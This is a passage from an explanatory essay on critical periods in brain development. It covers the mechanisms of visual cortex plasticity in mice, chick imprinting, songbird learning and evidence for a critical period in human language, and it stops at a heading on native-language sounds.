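In *A disinhibitory microcircuit initiates critical period plasticity in visual cortex*, Kuhlman, Olivas and colleagues (2013) found that a loss of inhibition can trigger plasticity, even if more inhibition opens the critical period. One day after they closed one eye of a young mouse, its PV interneurons fired less because they received less input from excitatory cells. The surrounding excitatory cells fired more, and ocular dominance shifted later. In adult mice, closing an eye produced no such drop in inhibition. Strengthening inhibition with a drug prevented the shift in ocular dominance in young mice, and reducing inhibition allowed it in adults.

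These findings are hard to reconcile with Hensch's report that diazepam does not block the shift in normal mice during the critical period. Differences in dose or timing may explain the conflict. But if the drop in inhibition is necessary, a theory has to explain why inhibition must first be strong and then weak.

*Synaptic plasticity onto inhibitory neurons as a mechanism for ocular dominance plasticity* offers an explanation. In the simplest version of its model, the change at each excitatory synapse depends on the firing rate of the input multiplied by the firing rate of the receiving cell. If the product is above a threshold of 26, the synapse strengthens by a fixed amount, up to a maximum. If it is below 26, the synapse weakens by the same amount. The threshold comes from the model, but the firing rates below are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

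- With both eyes open, the inputs from each eye fire at 6 and the cell also fires at 6. The product is 36 for both, so all the synapses stay at full strength.
- Closing one eye reduces its inputs to 2, and the cell, which has lost some of its drive, drops to 4. The products are 6 × 4 = 24 for the open eye and 2 × 4 = 8 for the closed one. Both are below 26, so both sets of synapses weaken equally and the balance between the eyes stays the same.
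- Inhibition then falls enough to bring the cell back to 6. The products are 36 for the open eye and 12 for the closed one, so only the closed eye's synapses weaken.

The drop in inhibition therefore rescues the open eye, but only if there is enough inhibition to lose. If inhibition lowers the cell's firing by just 0.2 before the critical period, removing all of it after the closure raises the firing only from 4 to 4.2, and 6 × 4.2 = 25.2 is still below the threshold. Adults have plenty of inhibition, but it no longer falls when an eye closes.

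A fuller version of the model adds a second threshold, at 15, below which synapses don't change. This accounts for the odd finding that some cells shift toward the closed eye. If a cell fires at only 3, the product is 18 for the open eye, whose synapses weaken, and 6 for the closed eye, whose synapses don't change. In recordings from mice, the cells that shifted toward the closed eye did tend to respond weakly.

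The model is less informative about how the critical period closes. It produces the adult state by holding fixed the synapses that excite inhibitory cells. This shows that the critical period would end if these synapses stopped changing, but not that it ends this way in the brain.

Toyoizumi, Miyamoto and colleagues (2013), in *A Theory of the Transition to Critical Period Plasticity*, explain the opening of the critical period differently. In the week before it begins, closing one eye weakens the response to both eyes and slows the refinement of the cortex's map of visual space, without favoring either eye. Since the cortex is already plastic, the theory has to explain why closing an eye has a different effect once the critical period begins.

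Toyoizumi and colleagues propose that maturing inhibition opens the critical period by changing which activity the cortex learns from. Cells fire spontaneously as well as in response to what the animal sees, and a closed eye produces as much spontaneous activity as an open one. While this activity dominates, the cortex has little basis for favoring either eye. Suppose that spontaneous input has a strength of 1 and visual input a strength of 2, and that maturing inhibition subtracts 0.8 from each. They fall to 0.2 and 1.2, so visual input goes from twice as strong as spontaneous input to six times as strong. If synapses change only when the cell responds above some minimum, spontaneous input may no longer affect them at all. The team recorded from freely moving mice and found that, when maturing inhibition opened the critical period, it suppressed spontaneous activity proportionally more than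 visual activity.

The two accounts are compatible. Inhibition could both make the cortex more responsive to vision and provide the reserve that the cortex loses when an eye closes. The second theory gives some support to Gorzek and Trachtenberg's view that the onset is not a switch from no plasticity to plasticity, though there is still a real change for maturing inhibition to explain.

### Why darkness delays the critical period

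How inhibition matures in the visual cortex depends on visual experience as well as age. According to *GABA through the Ages*, the strength of inhibition there triples before and during the critical period, but not in animals that grow up in the dark. The number of synapses that inhibitory cells form around the bodies of excitatory cells normally increases until day 28, and visual deprivation prevents this increase. At least two of the signals that drive the maturation depend on light. Animals in the dark make less BDNF in the visual cortex, and light triggers the movement of Otx2 from the retina.

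Mice reared in darkness from birth, like dark-reared kittens, remain sensitive to the closing of one eye well into adulthood, according to *Stability in the Face of Change*. Yet Toyoizumi and colleagues describe such mice as failing to enter the critical period. The test itself probably opens the critical period, which would explain the discrepancy. Experimenters have to bring the animals into the light to compare the effects of an open and a closed eye, and Priebe and McGee note that the critical period opens once dark-reared animals move to normal lighting.

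The critical period can open without vision. Mice that overproduce BDNF enter it on time even when reared in the dark, and they also develop sharp vision. Diazepam can also open it in dark-reared mice. Light normally matters because it causes inhibition to mature, and something else that has this effect can replace it.

### Nets around inhibitory cells

Most of the evidence suggests that the critical period ends because something begins to restrain the cortex's capacity for change, not because the cortex uses that capacity up. Researchers have found several molecules and structures, called brakes, that limit plasticity in the mature brain, and removing just one can make the adult cortex more plastic.

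Evidence that juvenile plasticity has returned has to be judged against a normal adult, which still has some plasticity. Priebe and McGee report that closing one eye for six days or more can still partly shift an adult mouse's ocular dominance, whereas four days are enough during the critical period. In a young mouse, the response to the closed eye weakens first and the response to the open eye strengthens later, while in an adult the main change is a slow strengthening of the response to the open eye. A convincing return of juvenile plasticity should therefore appear within about four days and include a weaker response to the closed eye.

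The best-known brake is the perineuronal net, a mesh of proteins and sugars that forms around some neurons as they mature, especially PV interneurons. The nets reach their adult density about when the critical period ends. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues injected the visual cortex of adult rats with chondroitinase, an enzyme that breaks down sugar chains in the nets. Closing one eye then shifted ocular dominance, which it did not do in untreated adults. Priebe and McGee call the effect modest.

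Chondroitinase cuts sugar chains throughout the material between brain cells, and the nets contain only 2 to 5 percent of the brain's supply of the molecules that carry these chains. The enzyme might therefore work by clearing physical obstacles to growing axons everywhere. Mice without the gene for Crtl1, a protein that links the parts of a net together, provide a more specific test. Their nets don't form properly, but the surrounding material looks normal, and they keep their ocular dominance plasticity as adults. Heimel and colleagues take this as evidence that closure depends on PV interneurons rather than on a general obstacle to growth. They suggest that a net may help a PV interneuron capture Otx2, which would keep the cell mature.

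A more recent experiment complicates this account. Grødem, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Differential impacts of germline and adult aggrecan knockout in PV+ neurons*, deleted the gene for aggrecan, a protein essential to the nets, from PV interneurons only. One group of mice lacked the gene in these cells from early development. In another group, a virus removed it in adulthood. The experimenters closed one eye of each adult mouse for four days and compared the groups:

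| Mice | PV interneurons with nets | Ocular dominance shift compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Normal controls | 57% | – |
| Aggrecan missing from early development | 0.4% | No significant difference |
| Aggrecan deleted in adulthood | 27% | Clear shift toward the open eye (p = 0.0023) |

Mice that grew up without aggrecan had almost no perineuronal nets, yet they were no more plastic than controls. Plasticity was higher than in controls when aggrecan was deleted in adulthood, although these mice still had about half the normal number of nets. Grødem and colleagues think that a brain that grows up without aggrecan compensates for it, and they found greater activity in the genes for two other components of the nets. The groups were small, with five to eight mice in each, and the difference between the two kinds of deletion was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). They also could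 not tell whether the adult deletion restored juvenile plasticity or only increased adult plasticity.

They also gave chondroitinase to the mice that had grown up without nets around their PV interneurons. The enzyme still reduced the firing of these cells, as it does in normal mice. So at least some of what researchers have attributed to the loss of nets probably comes from the enzyme's other effects.

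### Myelin, acetylcholine and silent synapses

Myelin, the fatty sheath that insulates axons, contains proteins that stop axons from growing. Neurons detect several of these proteins through a surface molecule called the Nogo receptor. In the visual cortex, myelin reaches its adult extent as the critical period closes. In 2005 Aaron McGee and colleagues found that mice born without the Nogo receptor still had critical-period plasticity as adults. The receptor also responds to molecules in perineuronal nets, so this experiment doesn't show how much of the restraint on plasticity comes from myelin alone.

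Lynx1 is a protein that reduces the response of certain receptors to acetylcholine, which neurons release when an animal is alert or attentive. Lynx1 levels in the visual cortex rise at the end of the critical period. Hirofumi Morishita and colleagues reported in 2010 that the visual cortex remains plastic in adult mice that lack the protein. Acetylcholine can therefore influence plasticity in the adult cortex, but Lynx1 normally limits this effect.

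Some of the changes occur at excitatory synapses. The young cortex has many silent synapses, which connect two cells but lack the working receptors to pass on an ordinary signal. They give the circuit a stock of unused connections that can quickly become active. Most of them disappear as the critical period ends. Deleting PSD-95, a protein that anchors receptors at the synapse, increases the number of silent synapses in adult mice and restores ocular dominance plasticity. Cells also change which genes they keep accessible as they mature, and interfering with this can make the adult cortex plastic too.

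Removing just one of these brakes makes a difference, so they can't each be enough to keep the critical period closed. More likely, they depend on one another, or each adds a little resistance and together they only just prevent the shift. They may all act through PV interneurons. The nets surround these cells, and directly reducing the cells' activity in adult mice produces plasticity that Priebe and McGee judge indistinguishable from that of the critical period. Suppressing the cells before the period closes can also extend it into adulthood.

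### Astrocytes

Astrocytes are star-shaped, non-neuronal cells that surround synapses and blood vessels and influence which synapses form and survive. In one of the earliest attempts to reopen the critical period, researchers injected immature astrocytes into the visual cortex of adult cats, and ocular dominance became plastic again. This suggested that mature astrocytes help keep the period closed.

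Later research has begun to identify the molecules involved. Connexin 30, a protein that forms channels between neighboring astrocytes, contributes to closure in mice by helping these cells mature. Another is CCN1, a protein that astrocytes release. The Transmitter's *Astrocytes stabilize circuits in adult mouse brain* describes experiments by Laura Sancho Fernandez, Nicola Allen and colleagues, published in 2025. The gene for CCN1 is nearly inactive in astrocytes at four weeks but much more active in adulthood. When the experimenters made young mice produce CCN1 early, circuits in their visual cortex stabilized too soon. When they prevented its usual rise, the cortex of adult mice became more plastic.

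Plasticity left these adults with fewer neurons specialized for using both eyes and with poor depth perception. A brake evidently protects what the animal has already learned, which may be one reason brakes evolved.

Mice with extra CCN1 had denser perineuronal nets, inhibitory cells that received more excitatory input, and more mature myelin-forming cells, so this one protein affects several of the other brakes. Marc Freeman, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the study, said that this was a lot for a single molecule to coordinate, so CCN1 may act on some of these cells only indirectly. It also may not be the relevant protein elsewhere in the brain, because its gene's activity varies between regions.

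### From light at eye opening to a closed critical period

None of this explains what makes the astrocytes mature. Ciaran Murphy-Royal, another neuroscientist commenting on the CCN1 study, said that there is "no big clock that gets you from birth to adulthood". In *Astrocyte glucocorticoid receptor signalling restricts neuronal plasticity*, Gegenhuber, Sonoda and colleagues (2026) propose that the signal is a glucocorticoid, a type of hormone better known for its role in stress.

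Researchers measured gene activity in about 71,000 cells from the visual cortex of mice aged 7 to 35 days, with half of the groups reared normally and half in the dark. In most types of cell, light had its strongest effect on genes that respond to a neuron's electrical activity. In astrocytes, however, light mainly affected stretches of DNA that bind the glucocorticoid receptor. This protein stays inactive outside the nucleus until a glucocorticoid hormone attaches to it, then enters the nucleus and changes which genes are active. The main glucocorticoid in mice is corticosterone, the counterpart of human cortisol.

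Gegenhuber and colleagues traced the process in steps:

1. Light reaches the eyes when they open, at about day 14. Corticosterone in the blood rises at this age in normal mice, but much less in mice kept in the dark.
2. The hormone activates the glucocorticoid receptor, which attaches to DNA at more than 6,000 sites where light increases its binding. This happens mainly in astrocytes, although most cells in the cortex have the receptor.
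3. The receptor changes the activity of astrocyte genes. About half of the genes that normally change as astrocytes mature after birth need it to do so, including the gene for connexin 30. Astrocytes without the receptor are smaller and send fewer fine branches among the synapses.
4. The mature astrocytes help to build the nets. Mice whose astrocytes lost the receptor at birth had thinner nets around their PV interneurons at day 35, and their astrocytes made more of the enzymes that break such material down.

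Some of the evidence for the hormone's role in the last step is causal. Giving corticosterone to dark-reared mice around day 14 restored some of the missing nets. Deleting the receptor from adult astrocytes also thinned the nets within three weeks, so the mature brain apparently needs the signal to maintain them.

To test plasticity, the team then injected 30- to 40-day-old mice with a virus that deletes the receptor from astrocytes in the visual cortex, waited for it to take effect, and closed one eye for three to four days. The response to the closed eye weakened and the response to the open eye grew, a shift more like juvenile plasticity than the slow adult kind. Control mice given an inactive version of the virus showed no clear shift.

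This result needs repeating because each group had only four or five mice. The deprived mice without the receptor differed clearly from deprived controls (p = 0.007), but only just from mice without the receptor whose eyes had stayed open (p = 0.0496). Some mice received the virus at 30 days, when the critical period was only just ending, so in these animals the deletion may have interrupted the last stages of closure rather than reversed it.

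Gegenhuber and colleagues claim to have shown that the receptor restricts plasticity, but say only that the process "may contribute to critical period closure". A direct test would be to remove the receptor early and see whether the critical period lasts longer than usual. It is also unclear how the change in astrocytes affects the synapses. Excitatory neurons near the altered astrocytes expressed axon-growth genes more strongly, which would fit with the circuit becoming easier to change. These neurons had fewer synapses from PV interneurons but received normal inhibitory currents from them, so a simple loss of inhibition doesn't explain the increased plasticity.

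The experiments suggest that light helps open the critical period by making inhibition mature, and that some days earlier it starts the maturation of astrocytes that may later help close it. If so, an animal reared in the dark would lack both signals, which would help explain why its critical period starts late and lasts so long. Early stress also raises corticosterone, so it might disturb the timing, but nobody has yet shown that it does so through this pathway in the visual cortex.

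### One brain area after another

The critical periods of inhibitory circuits in mice are also staggered across the senses. *Defining a critical period for inhibitory circuits within the somatosensory cortex* examined the area that receives signals from a mouse's whiskers. Depriving the mice of the whiskers on one side weakened the input that PV interneurons give to excitatory cells and reduced the distance it reaches. The experimenters started the deprivation at different ages and found that this sensitivity ended at around day 14, nearly a week before the critical period for ocular dominance begins.

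Toyoizumi and colleagues suggest how one critical period could make the next one possible. While a lower area's activity is mostly spontaneous, the area it feeds can learn little about the world. As inhibition matures in the lower area, its activity comes to reflect what the animal sees or hears, and the next area can learn from it. If inhibition then matures in the next area too, that area's own critical period can open. Critical periods would then open first in areas that handle simple features, such as the position of an edge, and later in areas that combine them.

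It would make sense for lower brain areas to fix their connections before higher ones, because a higher area that settled first would have learned a code that the lower area no longer used. Some fairly simple abilities do show evidence of such a sequence. For example, the visual map is refined before the balance between the eyes is set. For the highest areas, the sequence is mostly inferred from theory and from the order in which skills appear.

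The brakes probably differ between areas too. The glucocorticoid receptor seems to help astrocytes mature in much the same way in several regions, including the prefrontal cortex, but CCN1 is distributed less evenly. A treatment that released a brake in the visual cortex might therefore do little for language or movement.

### How much of this holds for humans?

Closing one eye has a similar effect in every mammal tested, and so do childhood cataracts in humans. But mice use their two eyes differently from us. Priebe and McGee report that about 45 percent of the fibers from a human eye go to the same side of the brain, compared with 4 percent in a mouse, and that the views from a mouse's two eyes overlap only in a central strip about 50 degrees wide. The mouse cortex also lacks the regular bands of cells that respond more strongly to one eye, which monkeys and humans have. A shift in the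 mouse's index therefore occurs in a small part of a less orderly visual cortex.

Researchers cannot test causes in healthy people by deleting a gene or dissolving a perineuronal net and then closing an eye, so they mostly compare tissue. Gegenhuber and colleagues reanalyzed existing measurements of gene activity and DNA in human cortex from early pregnancy to adolescence. In human astrocytes, the DNA stretches that bind the glucocorticoid receptor became steadily more accessible with age. Many of the genes that became more active were ones that the receptor regulates in mice, and their activity peaked in adolescence.

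This shows that the machinery is present in humans and changes in the expected direction, but not that it restrains plasticity. In mice the process begins when the eyes open to light, whereas in humans the same stretches of DNA start to become accessible in the last three months of pregnancy, before a baby has seen anything. The first signal in humans is therefore more likely to be the hormones that prepare a fetus for birth than light.

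## How do young birds learn whom to follow and what to sing?

Within hours of hatching, a chick or gosling will follow almost any conspicuous moving thing, and it soon prefers that thing to all others. Biologists call this filial imprinting, and in the wild the moving thing is nearly always the mother. Unlike a kitten with one eye closed, which has missed an experience it needed, a gosling that follows a person has learned well but from the wrong model. The question is whether it can learn something else later.

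Douglas Spalding described imprinting in chicks in 1873, and Konrad Lorenz studied it in goslings in the 1930s. In his best-known demonstration, Lorenz left half a clutch of greylag goose eggs with the goose and hatched the rest in an incubator, where he was the first thing the goslings saw. He then marked the goslings, put them all under a box with the mother nearby, and lifted the box. Those that had hatched under the goose ran to her, and the others ran to Lorenz. He concluded that imprinting happens only in a short period early in life and that nothing can reverse it. Later tests supported the short period, with some changes, but showed that imprinting can be reversed.

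### A choice between two objects

A chick that runs after a moving object may simply like moving objects, so the laboratory test has two stages. Experimenters hatch chicks in the dark and show each one a single object, often a rotating red box or blue cylinder lit from inside. Later they offer the chick both. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, gives the usual measure:

preference score = 100 × approach to the familiar object / total approach

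If a chick in a running wheel makes 80 of its 100 turns toward the object it trained with, it scores 80. A chick with no preference scores 50. Half the chicks train with the box and half with the cylinder, so that a general preference for red can't be mistaken for learning.

Fifteen minutes with one of these objects produced a preference that lasted at least two days. An hour produced about the same score, but the preference was harder to disrupt when the chicks spent time with the other object the next day. Sleep also affects imprinting. In one experiment, chicks that rested from 5 to 11 hours after training began had an average score of 85 the next day. Chicks that experimenters kept disturbing during those hours and let rest only afterwards scored 56 and showed no clear sign of having imprinted.

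Early in training, chicks prefer something slightly new. After 15 minutes with a colored object, they pressed a pedal to see a different color, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) suggests that this early preference may lead a chick to look at its mother from several sides, so that it can later recognize her from any of them.

### What chicks prefer before they have learned anything

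Gabriel Horn and colleagues traced the memory of the object to a small region of the chick's forebrain now known as the IMM. Destroying the region on both sides of the brain abolished learned preferences for boxes and cylinders. It only weakened the preference of chicks trained on a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the chicken's wild ancestor, so something besides learning was attracting them to the fowl.

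Horn and Mark Johnson took the stuffed bird apart, rearranged the pieces and found that the head and neck attracted the chicks. Later experiments narrowed this to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth. Chicks that have never seen a hen show this preference if they have had some mild stimulation, such as handling. The same chicks will also approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, an animal that eats chicks, so the preference is not specific to hens.

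Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues have found similar inborn preferences for movement. Chicks approach biological motion, the pattern of moving points that a walking animal produces, and objects that speed up and slow down by themselves. In *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3*, Lorenzi, Lemaire and colleagues (2021) kept chicks in the dark until they were tested, then showed them two red disks on screens, one moving steadily and one changing speed. Chicks tested on their first day after hatching preferred the disk that changed speed, but others tested on the third day had no preference.

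Johnson and Horn proposed that an inborn preference brings the chick close to something that is probably a hen, and that imprinting then teaches it which hen to follow. Imprinting can also influence the inborn preference. *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference* (Miura, Aoki and colleagues, 2018) describes chicks in which training on a rotating red toy brought out a preference for an animated walking chick, although the toy did not move like an animal.

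### Why chicks stop imprinting

Chicks imprint most readily from about day 1 to day 3. Learning helps to end this period, because a chick attached to one object avoids unfamiliar ones and so sees too little of them to form a second attachment. If no suitable object appears, the period can last a few more days, according to Lorenzi and colleagues. McCabe reports that chicks that at first avoid a second object can eventually imprint on it, so a chick's refusal to approach a new object does not show that it has lost the ability to learn about it.

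Chicks with nothing to imprint on also lose the ability to imprint, so learning alone cannot explain the loss. In 2012 Shinji Yamaguchi, Koichi Homma and colleagues kept chicks in the dark until training and found that they imprinted during the first three days but not on day 4. The team linked this to T3, the active form of thyroid hormone. T3 in the chick's brain peaks around hatching and falls to a low level by day 5. Imprinting raises it again, because an enzyme in the brain's small blood vessels converts more of the circulating thyroid hormone into T3. When the team blocked the enzyme, chicks imprinted poorly.

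Injecting the thyroid hormone T3 half an hour before training allowed chicks to imprint on day 4 or day 6. Caffeine did not have this effect on day 4, so the hormone probably did not work just by making the chicks more alert. By day 8 a first injection no longer helped much, so something else must keep the window closed at that age. *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching* (2023) found that interrupting the hormone's production shortly before hatching impaired imprinting.

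One result of the 2012 experiments does not fit the idea that learning closes the window. Chicks that had imprinted on one object on day 1 could imprint on another on day 4, even with the action of T3 blocked, and they still remembered the first object. Chicks that had received T3 on day 1 without any training could imprint as late as day 8, so an early surge of the hormone apparently leaves the brain ready to learn for some time. Perhaps the window could close in two ways, since the first attachment may limit what a chick is willing to approach, while the hormone may affect whether it can learn from an object once the chick is near it.

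The hormone's effects extend beyond imprinting. *Perihatch surge of thyroid hormone drives cognitive flexibility in newborn chicks* (2024) found that imprinted chicks coped better than others when the rules of a task changed, and that T3 gave unimprinted chicks a similar advantage. In Lorenzi and colleagues' experiment, T3 on day 3 also restored the inborn preference for objects that change speed, but only in females. This result is harder to interpret because females injected without the hormone preferred the disk moving at a steady speed, so the injection itself seems to have affected them.

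Knudsen gives filial imprinting as an example of a true critical period, but laboratory chicks do change their preferences. Chicks that had first become attached to a green ball came to prefer a blue one after long exposure to it, and the reverse was also true. However, Johan Bolhuis and Patrick Bateson reported in 1990 that the preference for the first object eventually returned in both groups. Imprinting therefore has a critical period if the criterion is whether the chick keeps a memory of the first object, but only a sensitive period if the criterion is whether the chick can learn to follow another.

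### Memorizing a song and practicing it

A chick can immediately act on what it learns, but a young songbird has to store a song in memory before it can sing it. In the first phase of learning, the bird memorizes an adult tutor's song. In the second, it practices, listens to itself and adjusts its voice until its song matches the memory.

Only male zebra finches sing, and their memorization and practice phases overlap. A young male memorizes song mainly between about day 25 and day 65. *Dynamic transcriptome landscape in the song nucleus HVC* puts his first attempts at about day 30 and his fixed adult song at about day 90. White-crowned sparrows memorize between about day 10 and day 50, practice mostly months later, and settle on a song around their first spring. By then they may not have heard the song they memorized for more than half a year.

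In the 1960s, Peter Marler raised the sparrows by hand and played them tapes of song at different ages to find out when they learn. As adults, they sang songs they had heard between about 10 and 50 days of age, but not songs they had heard only before or after that period. Birds that heard only the song of another species, the song sparrow, did not learn it and grew up singing like birds that had heard no song at all. Such birds sing simple whistles that keep only some features of the normal song.

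Jill Soha and Marler later found one of the cues the birds use. White-crowned sparrows begin their song with a long whistle, and when the experimenters put this whistle in front of phrases from other species, young sparrows copied the foreign phrases. An inborn preference for the whistle directs the young bird to a model, rather like the preference for the hen's head.

Masakazu Konishi showed in 1965 that a young white-crowned sparrow must hear itself sing to reproduce the adult song it has memorized. He deafened young sparrows that had heard adult song but had not yet begun to sing, and they failed to reproduce it. Their song was even less structured than that of isolated birds with normal hearing, which suggests that an isolated bird, with no tutor's song to match, still compares its voice with a rough inborn standard. Sparrows deafened after their song had become fixed went on singing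 it much as before.

### Taped and living tutors

The age limits that Marler found depended partly on his use of tapes. In 1984 Luis Baptista and Lewis Petrinovich reported that white-crowned sparrows that first met a living tutor at 50 days of age, the limit for learning from tapes, could still learn its song. Some even copied a strawberry finch, a species only distantly related to them. The comparison does not make clear why a living tutor is more effective, because a bird in the next cage can respond to its pupil and may also provide more song than a tape.

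The chemical dopamine, which many neurons release in response to rewarding or important events, seems to help young zebra finches learn their song. Masashi Tanaka, Richard Mooney and colleagues reported in 2018 that a living tutor, but not a loudspeaker, excites dopamine neurons that connect to HVC, a cluster of forebrain neurons that controls song. Blocking dopamine's action in HVC prevented young birds from copying a live tutor. *Female calls promote song learning in male juvenile zebra finches* (2024) found that the calls of females also improve a young male's song, although females provide no song to copy.

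Isolation extends the critical period in songbirds, as it does in chicks and as darkness does in kittens. Zebra finches raised with a tutor copy little new song after about day 65. Lucy Eales found in 1985 that finches raised without a tutor could still learn from a male they met after that age, so age alone does not end song learning.

### Inhibition of syllables already learned

Recordings from HVC suggest how learning could end the critical period. Vallentin, Kosche and colleagues (2016), in *Inhibition protects acquired song segments during vocal learning in zebra finches*, recorded from the HVC neurons that drive singing while the birds listened to their tutor's song. In juveniles, the tutor's song made these neurons fire. In adults that had finished learning, inhibitory neurons suppressed this response, so the tutor's song could no longer influence the cells that produce the bird's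 own song. Among young birds at different stages of learning, the strength of this inhibition was related to how much of the song a bird had learned but not to its age.

The team then used artificial songs to control what each bird learned and when, as Vallentin describes in *Songbirds Need a Good Role Model While They Are Learning to Sing*. A young bird first mastered one syllable, A. The experimenters then added a second, B, to make the model song ABAB. While the bird sang A fluently but B still clumsily, inhibition was stronger when it listened to A than when it listened to B. The same bird at the same age was thus closed to one syllable but still open to another, a pattern that a brake acting on all of HVC at a certain age could not produce.

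The recordings show that inhibition and learning develop together, but not that inhibition stops further learning. *Disinhibition enables vocal repertoire expansion after a critical period* (2024) reports a more direct test, in which older zebra finches could add to their songs when experimenters reduced inhibition. The song system also changes in other ways as the critical period ends, including the stabilization of perineuronal nets, so inhibition may not be the only thing that limits learning.

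Song learning also seems to be fairly separate from other learning. *Variation in song structure does not predict associative learning performance* (2026) tested 44 adult males from a colony whose ten founding males had all sung close copies of one song. Differences in their songs did not predict how well the 44 males learned associations in another task.

### Songs that improve over generations

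Young zebra finches will copy the abnormal song of a male that grew up without hearing song. Such males hold some syllables too long, stutter others and sing with an irregular rhythm. In *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*, Fehér and colleagues (2009) housed 13 young males one at a time with such adults to test what happens when young birds hear only this abnormal song.

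The pupils usually copied all their tutor's syllables, but copied some inaccurately. They matched the length of syllables shorter than about 230 milliseconds almost exactly, but shortened longer ones. One pupil cut a syllable from 367 to 243 milliseconds. When a single syllable dominated the tutor's song, pupils reduced its share to between 20 and 30 percent. These changes mostly brought the songs closer to normal song, whereas random mistakes would have changed them in every direction.

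Some of the pupils then became tutors, and this continued for up to five generations. The measurements suggest why the changes accumulate. Among the long syllables, each extra millisecond in the tutor's version added only about 0.56 milliseconds to the pupil's. If every generation kept 56 percent of whatever exceeds 230 milliseconds, a 400-millisecond syllable would shrink to 325 milliseconds, then 283, then 260.

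The real songs approached normal ones within three or four generations. On a score that combines several acoustic features, the isolated birds averaged 1.3 and normal birds −0.4. The first pupils averaged 0.3 and later generations 0.03, so the biggest change came in the first generation. The evidence for further improvement is weaker because the later generations included only eight birds. Their sounds also still changed less rapidly than those of normal birds. The team also started a colony with one isolated male and three females in a soundproofed refrigerator. Songs there moved toward normal too, but the team could judge this only qualitatively.

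Young finches' inborn biases can therefore produce nearly normal song over generations, as each generation changes the songs it learns from the one before, but they are not enough to produce normal song in one lifetime. The experiment does not show what the biases are. Young birds might remember some sounds better than others, or find some easier to sing.

A zoo population of regent honeyeaters, a critically endangered Australian songbird, has not recovered its song in this way. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* (2026) describes how zoos founded the population from nestlings in 1995 and have since kept young males together during the period when they learn to sing. As adults, these males still sound like warbling juveniles. A likely reason is that they learn from one another and not from older males, so small improvements cannot accumulate. Zoo-bred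 females prefer this abnormal song to that of wild males, which may keep released birds from breeding with wild ones. Over three years, the researchers tried to teach the wild song to six groups of zoo-bred males, which differed mainly in group size and tutoring method.

### Birds that learn new songs every year

Zebra finches and white-crowned sparrows normally learn one song and keep it for life. Canaries drop some syllables from their songs and add others from year to year, and starlings and mockingbirds also learn new sounds as adults. Biologists call birds that learn this way open-ended learners. They show that a songbird can master a complicated song without permanently losing the ability to learn another.

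Seasonal growth of the brain's song nuclei does not by itself make a bird able to learn again. Fernando Nottebohm found in 1981 that one of these nuclei, HVC, is about twice as large in male canaries in spring as in fall, which seemed to explain how they could learn again each year. But Eliot Brenowitz and colleagues reported in 1991 that the song nuclei of rufous-sided towhees also grow and shrink with the seasons, although adult towhees do not change their songs. If inhibition in HVC protects a finished song in zebra finches, it should weaken every year in canaries before they add new syllables. Recordings like those of Vallentin and colleagues could test this.

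## Is there a critical period for learning a language?

People can learn a new language at any age, but those who start at 30 rarely sound like those who started at 3. In 1959 the Montreal neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Lamar Roberts proposed that the brain loses its readiness to learn language at about age nine. Eric Lenneberg, who made the idea famous in 1967, placed the critical period between about age two and puberty. He thought it ended when language came to depend mainly on one hemisphere of the brain, usually the left. Much of his evidence came from people who had lost their speech after brain injuries. Children usually recovered it, but adults often made little progress after the first five months.

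The proposed mechanism did not last. Stephen Krashen reanalyzed the clinical records in the 1970s and concluded that the hemispheres specialize well before puberty. The hypothesis itself survived, but it has to be considered separately for first and second languages. Someone who learns no language at all in childhood is in a very different position from someone who learns Korean at home and English at 20. Age may also affect the learning of sounds, grammar and vocabulary differently. Few researchers propose a critical period for vocabulary, since adults go on learning words all their lives.

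### Deaf people who learned to sign late

Most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom do not sign. A child who can't hear speech may therefore grow up in an otherwise ordinary family but not encounter a usable language until school, sometimes as late as the teens.

Elissa Newport tested deaf adults who had used American Sign Language daily for at least 30 years. Some had signed from birth, some had started at ages 4 to 6 and some after 12. Those who started earlier were still better at producing and understanding the parts of signs that carry grammatical information. All three groups had mastered basic word order, so a late start impaired only some parts of grammar.

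These results don't show whether the trouble comes from learning sign language late or from learning any language late. Rachel Mayberry separated the two by studying people who had grown up hearing and speaking English, lost their hearing in later childhood and only then learned to sign. They recalled signed sentences better than people born deaf who had started signing at similar ages, even though sign language was their second language. In 2002 Mayberry and colleagues reported a similar pattern for English. Deaf adults who had signed from infancy did about as well in English as hearing adults who had grown up with a different spoken language, but deaf adults with little early language of any kind did poorly.

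This is the best evidence for a critical period in human language. Learning one language early seems to make later ones learnable, even when one is signed and the other spoken, and decades of practice do not make up for missing it. Children who miss a language in early childhood also miss conversation, stories and much of school, so the harm may not come only from the effect on a brain circuit for grammar.

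Children can also improve on poor input. Jenny Singleton and Newport described a deaf boy, known as Simon, whose parents had both learned to sign late and made many errors. Simon saw hardly any other signing, yet he used the grammar more consistently than his parents. Similarly, young zebra finches tutored by males raised in isolation produce a more normal song than their tutors.

### Isolated children and early strokes

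The best-known case is weak evidence for a critical period. In 1970 the authorities in Los Angeles found a 13-year-old girl, known as Genie, whose father had kept her strapped to a chair and almost never let anyone speak to her. She learned many words in the following years but never acquired normal grammar, though researchers dispute how far she got. Her father had judged her mentally disabled soon after birth, and nobody can now say whether he was right. Her years of abuse and isolation could also have impaired her learning. Isabelle, who was shut away with a mother who could neither hear nor speak, learned language quickly after she was found at six and a half. Her faster learning is consistent with a critical period because she was half Genie's age, but she had also had her mother's company.

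Strokes provide better-controlled evidence about where in the brain language can develop. A large stroke in the left hemisphere often leaves an adult with lasting difficulty speaking or understanding language. In 2022, Newport and colleagues described teenagers and young adults who had suffered such a stroke around the time of birth. These participants processed sentences in areas of the right hemisphere that mirror the usual ones on the left, and did about as well as their healthy siblings on language tests.

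This may not be the kind of takeover that Makin and Krakauer doubt, though it looks like one. Brain scans published in 2020 showed that healthy children of four to six use both hemispheres to understand sentences, and that they rely less on the right one as they grow. The infants who had strokes may therefore have kept a capacity that other people lose. The stroke group was also small and had fairly simple injuries, and many children do much worse after an early stroke.

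### The sounds of a native language

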